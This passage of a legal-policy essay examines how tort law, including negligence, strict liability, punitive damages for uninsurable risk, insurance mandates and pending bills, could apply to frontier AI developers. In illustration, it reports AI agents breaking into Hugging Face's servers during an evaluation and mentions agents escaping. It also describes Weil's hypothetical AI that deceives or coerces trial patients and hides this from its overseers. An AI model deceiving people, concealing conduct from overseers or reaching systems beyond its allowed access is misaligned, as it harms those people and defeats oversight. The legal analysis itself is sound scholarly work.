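In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale Law School professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which frontier systems run. He considers negligence flexible enough for a technology with so many uses. He also thinks the law should take account of benefits that go to people other than the developer, and that negligence does this better than strict liability. He discusses those benefits together with misuse, where the problem is sharpest.

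An invented example shows why. Suppose that releasing a model earns its developer $10 million and brings everyone else another $50 million in benefits, but criminals use it to do $20 million of harm that reasonable safeguards can't prevent. The release leaves society $40 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the criminals' harm and would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, it wouldn't be liable for that harm and would release it. If the harm were $80 million instead, the release would leave society $20 million worse off, and only strict liability would stop it.

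The better rule therefore depends on how the outside benefits compare with the harm, and nobody has good figures for either. Weil's SUV example also weakens Ramakrishnan's point. If courts don't ask whether an activity is worth its risks, they aren't weighing its outside benefits either, and a careful developer can go ahead regardless of their size. Weil also argues that if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, companies will have strong reasons to invest even after paying for the harm. That is plausible for a product with many paying customers, but less so for a model that a company gives away.

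The misuse objection has little force in Hugging Face's case, because no outsider turned the agents against it. For cases like this, Ramakrishnan would change negligence law. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, he would let the victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Breaking into a company's servers is an obvious candidate. The rule would also help the phishing victims in Weil's example, who might not be able to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. The developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had been careful, so the victim would bear any loss that care could not have prevented.

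Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious problem because society relies on developers to discover those risks. But negligence liability also discourages them, perhaps more than strict liability does, because an internal report that agents are escaping can prove that the company knew of the danger and did too little. Under strict liability, the company owes compensation whether it knew or not, although it might still prefer not to create records that link its model to the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule will be enough, and that governments or independent experts need power to check developers' work in advance.

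### Is the developer a shipper or a carrier?

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is much like Cyanamid, the shipper, because other people decide how to run the model. One that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access is more like the railroad. There was no handover at Hugging Face, because OpenAI made the models, set the test and ran the agents. It therefore resembles the balloonist in *Guille* more than it resembles Cyanamid.

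For deployed models, Porcaro suggests that the law might hold the company hosting the model and the user jointly and severally liable, which would let a victim collect the full amount from either. Posner's possible exception for manufacturers that could make a less hazardous substitute might also apply. AI developers have some ability to make one, because they can leave out the specific cybersecurity training that improves a model's hacking skills. But Porcaro notes that models also gain those skills in other ways, so leaving out the training might not make the model safe.

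### Stolen data and innocent bystanders

Hugging Face's biggest obstacle may be the kind of harm it suffered. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage when identifying ultrahazardous activities, and section 20 refers expressly to physical harm. Acrylonitrile had contaminated the ground under the Blue Island yard, whereas the agents at Hugging Face gained access to data. Porcaro thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects, such as disabling hospital equipment. A plaintiff could then argue that testing hacking agents creates a risk of physical harm. That argument would help a patient injured in such an attack, but a company seeking to recover the cost of a data breach would still need the court to extend the doctrine.

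Negligence law has a similar gap, so Ramakrishnan asks courts to expand the duty of care to let victims recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. A company in Hugging Face's position may therefore need a change in the law under either negligence or strict liability.

Hugging Face has a better case than the railroad in one respect. Sykes thought the railroad had assumed the risk, but Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's evaluation and had no chance to refuse it or set a price. Hugging Face works in the AI industry, but hosting models does not mean agreeing to be attacked by them. OpenAI could argue that strict liability would give platforms less reason to secure their servers, but that seems a small worry because platforms have to protect themselves against human hackers anyway.

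### The suits pending in California

Two suits in San Francisco Superior Court concern these dangers, but neither is a damages claim by a victim. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

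California sued OpenAI alone on November 16 under the same statute and for public nuisance. It seeks orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The captions of the two complaints cite the Unfair Competition Law and, in California's case, the nuisance statute, but neither lists strict liability for an ultrahazardous activity.

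A judge could therefore decide both suits without saying whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. The nonprofits also want to halt the activity itself, whereas New York's highest court let the blasters in *Spano* continue as long as they paid for the damage. Bot Mutiny found no reported ruling in the nonprofits' case as of November 13. In July, Porcaro had predicted that someone would eventually argue in court that AI is ultrahazardous, and he expected the claim to come from a data breach or a scam. Hugging Face, or one of the customers whose datasets the agents reached, could raise the question directly by suing OpenAI for its losses.

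## How would strict liability deal with an AI catastrophe too large to compensate?

Strict liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only if the company expects to pay for it. Cyanamid could have paid the $981,022.75 cleanup bill, but an AI developer might cause a disaster that costs far more than the developer owns or leaves nobody able to sue. Filan (2024) raised the second problem, that a lawsuit is too late after the world ends, while interviewing Weil about his liability proposal on the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

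Weil replied that a disaster could be too large to compensate even if it fell well short of extinction. It might stop the courts from functioning, or the damages might exceed what the company and its insurers could pay. In 2024 he believed that liability policies topped out at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths, while damages for a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Harm is compensable if the defendant or its insurer can pay the damages, and the risk of any larger harm is uninsurable.

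Bankruptcy also limits how much a company has to lose. As Weil wrote in the magazine Noema, a company already facing ruin has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. On the podcast he imagined a developer with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion, but the expected loss to everyone is $80 billion at $10 million for each of eight billion lives, even without counting future generations.

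Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. That is a judgment about AI rather than law, and many people reject it. If it is right, ordinary strict liability would not cover most of the expected harm. Weil would therefore add compulsory insurance and punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable risk a developer took.

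### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish or deter. Weil would award them after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, or $10 million in all.

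Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would give each patient $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so that the developer pays for the risk it imposed on everyone else.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

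S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the conduct could be expected to cause.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
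- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

In the clinical trial, every patient has the same kind of injury, so EP / EA is 1. Each has suffered a hundredth of the harm and receives a hundredth of the $2 billion.

The size of the award depends heavily on CT. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he also says that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. These amounts can be very different. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, so N is $100 million, and the only smaller accident it might cause has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. If the jury uses actual harm, the award after the smaller accident is $100 million, and the developer's expected payment is only $100,000. For the expected payment to be $100 million, the award must be $100 billion.

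Weil's definition produces the larger figure because the formula divides by the expected harm, which is a thousandth of the actual harm. By the same reasoning, $2 billion is enough in the clinical trial only if an accident of that kind was almost certain. If the chance was 1 in 10, the patients should receive $20 billion.

### Who could pay the award?

A punitive award of $100 billion is ten times the largest insurance policy Weil knew of, so it may also be too large to collect. His paper put the limit of insurable harm at $1 trillion, but he told Filan that courts should start with a low limit and let developers prove they can insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would then pay ordinary damages up to that amount, and only the risk of larger losses would count toward punitive damages.

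His insurance requirement would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A regulator might estimate the worst harm the model could do and require that much coverage. A developer could deploy the model only if it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to put up enough capital to self-insure. It would therefore start paying for the risk at deployment, before any accident. An insurer would also have to agree that the model was safe enough, which matters most when the developer's executives dismiss the danger.

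But the insurer's liability has a limit too. An insurer that has sold a $10 billion policy has little reason to study harm beyond that amount. If the regulator demands coverage for a $100 trillion loss, nobody can sell it and the requirement becomes a ban. If the regulator demands less, the public still bears some of the risk. The regulator therefore decides how much danger to allow when it sets the required amount, even though Weil presents liability as a way to avoid leaving that decision to regulators.

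State law may also keep insurers from paying punitive damages. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), the California Supreme Court relied on the state's policy against letting a wrongdoer pass them on to an insurer. That policy makes sense when the damages punish malice, but less so when they are a charge for risk. A legislature adopting Weil's scheme would need to write that distinction into the statute.

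Requiring insurance cannot replace liability, because insurers charge little to cover harm that courts will never make them pay for. LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), sent to a California working group on frontier models, pointed out that premiums stop tracking risk if companies are not liable for the harm they cause.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described another way to raise money, shared residual liability, under which AI companies would pay part of the cost of one another's catastrophic failures. Each company would then have a financial reason to share safety techniques with its rivals and to worry about the least careful of them, which could improve behavior across the industry. The scheme would do less for victims, since a few companies together have only several times the assets of one, and a catastrophe could cost thousands of times as much.

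### Fewer accidents, same catastrophe

Weil's scheme depends on warning shots, which are compensable accidents that reveal an uninsurable risk. A developer might respond by preventing these accidents without reducing the larger risk. For example, it could train a model never to deceive patients in small trials without removing whatever would lead a more capable version to seize a bigger opportunity.

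Weil proposes larger punitive awards where the small harm and the large risk are closely linked. Suppose that half of a system's compensable harm comes from deception, with an EP of 1, and half from ordinary software faults, with an EP of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the victims of deception receive five-sixths of the punitive damages. The developer has much more to gain from preventing deception than from fixing the other faults.

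This changes each plaintiff's share of the money but not the total, because the formula divides each EP by the average. Even if every accident is only weakly linked to catastrophe, the developer owes all of N. Weil counts this as a strength. A developer that makes accidents rarer without reducing the catastrophic risk pays less compensation but the same punitive damages, unless it eliminates the accidents altogether.

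That holds only while the developer can pay. Take an expected uninsurable loss of $100 million and a developer that can pay at most $10 billion. If a warning shot has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the right award is $10 billion, which the developer can just pay. If the developer reduces the chance to 1 in 1,000, the right award becomes $100 billion, but the victims can still collect only $10 billion. The developer's expected payment drops from $100 million to $10 million, although the chance of catastrophe has not changed. A developer can therefore save money by making warning shots rarer, long before it eliminates them. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if warning shots are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to think they are.

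### Can a jury estimate the chance of catastrophe?

A judge would decide whether the law allows punitive damages, and a jury would set the amount after hearing experts for both sides. Weil suggests that the experts examine specific routes to disaster, using some tests to estimate the chance that the model is capable of each one and others to estimate the chance that a capable model would do it. If there is a 1 percent chance that a model could help release a pathogen, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would do so if it could, the combined chance is one in a million. Multiplying each route's combined chance by its harm and adding the results gives a minimum for N, since the experts may have missed some routes.

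Weil would have the jury judge the risk as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or deployed the model. Experts could use the accident to decide which routes to catastrophe to study, but he does not want them to raise their risk estimates because it happened. Elsewhere he argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator to judge risk because the way a system failed gives new information about how risky it was. These positions are compatible only insofar as the failure shows what the developer should already have known. The jury would have to ignore anything else the failure revealed, and so would lose some of the advantage he claims for it.

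He is not very worried about juries' mistakes, because developers respond to the award they expect, and errors in both directions can cancel out. But estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by factors of a hundred, and errors that large do not fully cancel. Suppose the true chance of a $1 trillion loss is 1 in 10,000, so the right award is $100 million. If half of juries estimate 1 in 1,000 and half estimate 1 in 100,000, they award $1 billion and $10 million. The average award is $505 million, about five times the right amount.

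A fixed rule would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that raises damages with the number of items an accident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil found it arbitrary because it weights every item equally and many are matters of degree. He would accept a better formula, and a legislature could require juries to use it, but he told Filan that nobody yet knew how to write one.

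Weil also argues that regulators face the same problem, because they too must know how large a risk is before deciding how much safety to require. This is partly right, but a regulator can order a cheap precaution, such as isolating a test environment, once it concludes that the risk is large enough to justify the cost. A jury applying Weil's formula, by contrast, has to estimate the size of the whole risk.

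### Legal limits on punitive damages

Under current law, a plaintiff usually has to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages. Weil would drop that requirement, because a careful developer can still impose an uninsurable risk on other people. State courts have the power to make this change, and legislatures could make it by statute.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. In Weil's clinical trial example, the multiple is 200. At nine times, the patients would receive $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion, and the developer would avoid more than 95 percent of the charge. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, and a court might accept one when the potential harm was enormous. But a legislature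 cannot remove a constitutional limit by statute. It might do better to charge developers for uninsurable risk through a tax or fee, although Weil doubts that anyone can measure the risk well enough at deployment to set one.

Paying $20 million to someone who lost $100,000 is also odd, and it might encourage people to take chances with a dangerous system in the hope of a windfall. Weil's paper discusses diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would weaken that temptation without reducing what the developer pays.

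### Centerpiece or gap-filler?

In a 2024 article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described tort law as one of several ways to influence frontier developers. They thought it worth exploring partly because a federal regulatory regime would probably need legislation. According to Weil, they saw tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrived and doubted it could deal with very large harms. They also worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that reckless developers would ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

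Weil wants to rely mainly on liability, with regulation filling the gaps. His main reason is that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no agency can write rules that would ensure its safety. Rules can make companies adopt established precautions, but a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes also has reason to look for new ones. A LawAI commentary similarly argues, about safety plans, that developers should ask how to make a system safe, not which requirements to meet so that an attorney general can't prove a violation.

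The three authors suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It limited the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to insure up to the limit, which left the public with the risk of any losses above it. Weil objected that this makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophe. He also thought that regulators knew how to make nuclear plants safe but did not know how to do this for frontier AI.

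Weil has the better argument about incentives, but the obstacles to punitive damages are too serious for them to provide most of the deterrence soon. His proposal also involves a good deal of regulation, since someone has to measure dangerous capabilities, set the amount of insurance and stop developers that can't obtain it. Weil calls the insurance requirement a bit of a hybrid. He also wants legislation, because companies respond to the liability they expect, and a statute can set those expectations before the first accident reaches a court.

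### Innovation, open models and foreign developers

Weil, like Shavell, would subsidize AI work that benefits outsiders so that strict liability doesn't suppress it, and he notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars in subsidies. This is sound in principle, but a state that adopts strict liability can't make Congress adjust the subsidies to match.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest case. Their developers often earn nothing from a given user, so they can't add the cost of insurance to the price. They also can't withdraw a model after an accident. Weil's method of estimating CT assumes that a company will take a misaligned system off the market, but copies of an open model would remain in use and might cause harm for years.

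*Stop Losing on AI Liability* calls for a federal law that would override state rules and separate the liability of users from that of researchers, with "good samaritan" protections for developers of language models. This would protect open research and make whoever misused the model pay for the harm. But a terrorist who misused the model is unlikely to have the money to compensate the victims, and the developer would have no financial reason to consider misuse before releasing it.

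Liability also does not cover some effects of open models. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out a system that injures someone. No court would make Meta pay for that injury, so he thinks some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

Strict liability would also be hard to enforce abroad. A US judgment has little effect on a developer with no assets in the country, and strict liability at home gives companies a reason to move. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries such as the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible. Liability would also be much less effective if a government took over its country's AI companies.

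### The model bill

*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in July 2026. The bill's definition of catastrophic harm covers at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and damage over twelve months can be added together to reach their respective thresholds. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and controls a sufficiently capable general-purpose model. The 10²⁶ figure is in brackets so that each state can choose its own.

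Section 5(a) of the bill treats developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity as a matter of law, so victims would not have to argue the point under section 520 or section 20. A court would not need to ask whether reasonable care could remove the risk or whether the activity is common. Developers also could not defend themselves by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, which rules out the argument that a misaligned model is like a defective tank car.

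Posner hesitated to make the manufacturer pay for an accident that happened in a carrier's hands, but Tsalidis would make frontier developers pay even when another company was running the model. All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, while independent companies that host or deploy it would be exempt from liability under the act. Contracts could not shift the cost to those companies. Developers that publish a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm in the five years after publication, including harm from modified versions.

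The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary, describes frontier development as ultrahazardous "only when" it causes catastrophic harm. Section 5(a) of the bill declares it ultrahazardous without that condition. Section 5(b) limits strict liability under the act to catastrophic harm, but section 8 preserves all existing common-law claims. The victim of a smaller accident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, could therefore cite the declaration in an ordinary strict liability suit. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to cover only catastrophes. A state that wants to avoid this dispute should rewrite section 5(a).

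The bill only partly addresses Weil's problem. It removes the need to prove carelessness, but it does not provide for punitive damages based on uninsurable risk or require insurance. The patients in Weil's clinical trial would get nothing under the bill because $10 million of harm to 100 people is far below its thresholds, even though a developer can still pay for that kind of accident. The bill would be most useful for disasters costing from about $1 billion up to whatever the developer and its insurers can afford. The state attorney general could also seek civil penalties, but the maximum for most violations is $5 million, far less than an expected loss of $2 billion.

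### Proposals in Congress and Illinois

Federal legislation would apply in every state, whichever Restatement its courts follow. In October 2026, Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had drafted the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm.

The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with regulation. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, also want mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could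 adopt stronger protections. The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2 (Targeted News Service), and the bill was still a draft on December 4.

On that description, a court would ask what the model did and whether anyone intended it, not whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. This test fits Weil's clinical trial well, and it could reach accidents far smaller than those in the model bill. Misuse is harder to classify. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a weapon and the model provides that help, the terrorist intended the result but the developer did not, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

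Illinois, whose law Posner was trying to predict, has considered moving the other way. *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (Tech Newsday, April 2026) described SB 3444, which would limit when people can sue developers over "critical harms". The thresholds are close to those in the model bill and include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. To be protected, a developer would have to show that it did not act intentionally or recklessly and that it had published safety and transparency reports. A merely careless developer could therefore escape liability for a disaster, even though it would have to pay for a smaller accident under ordinary negligence law.
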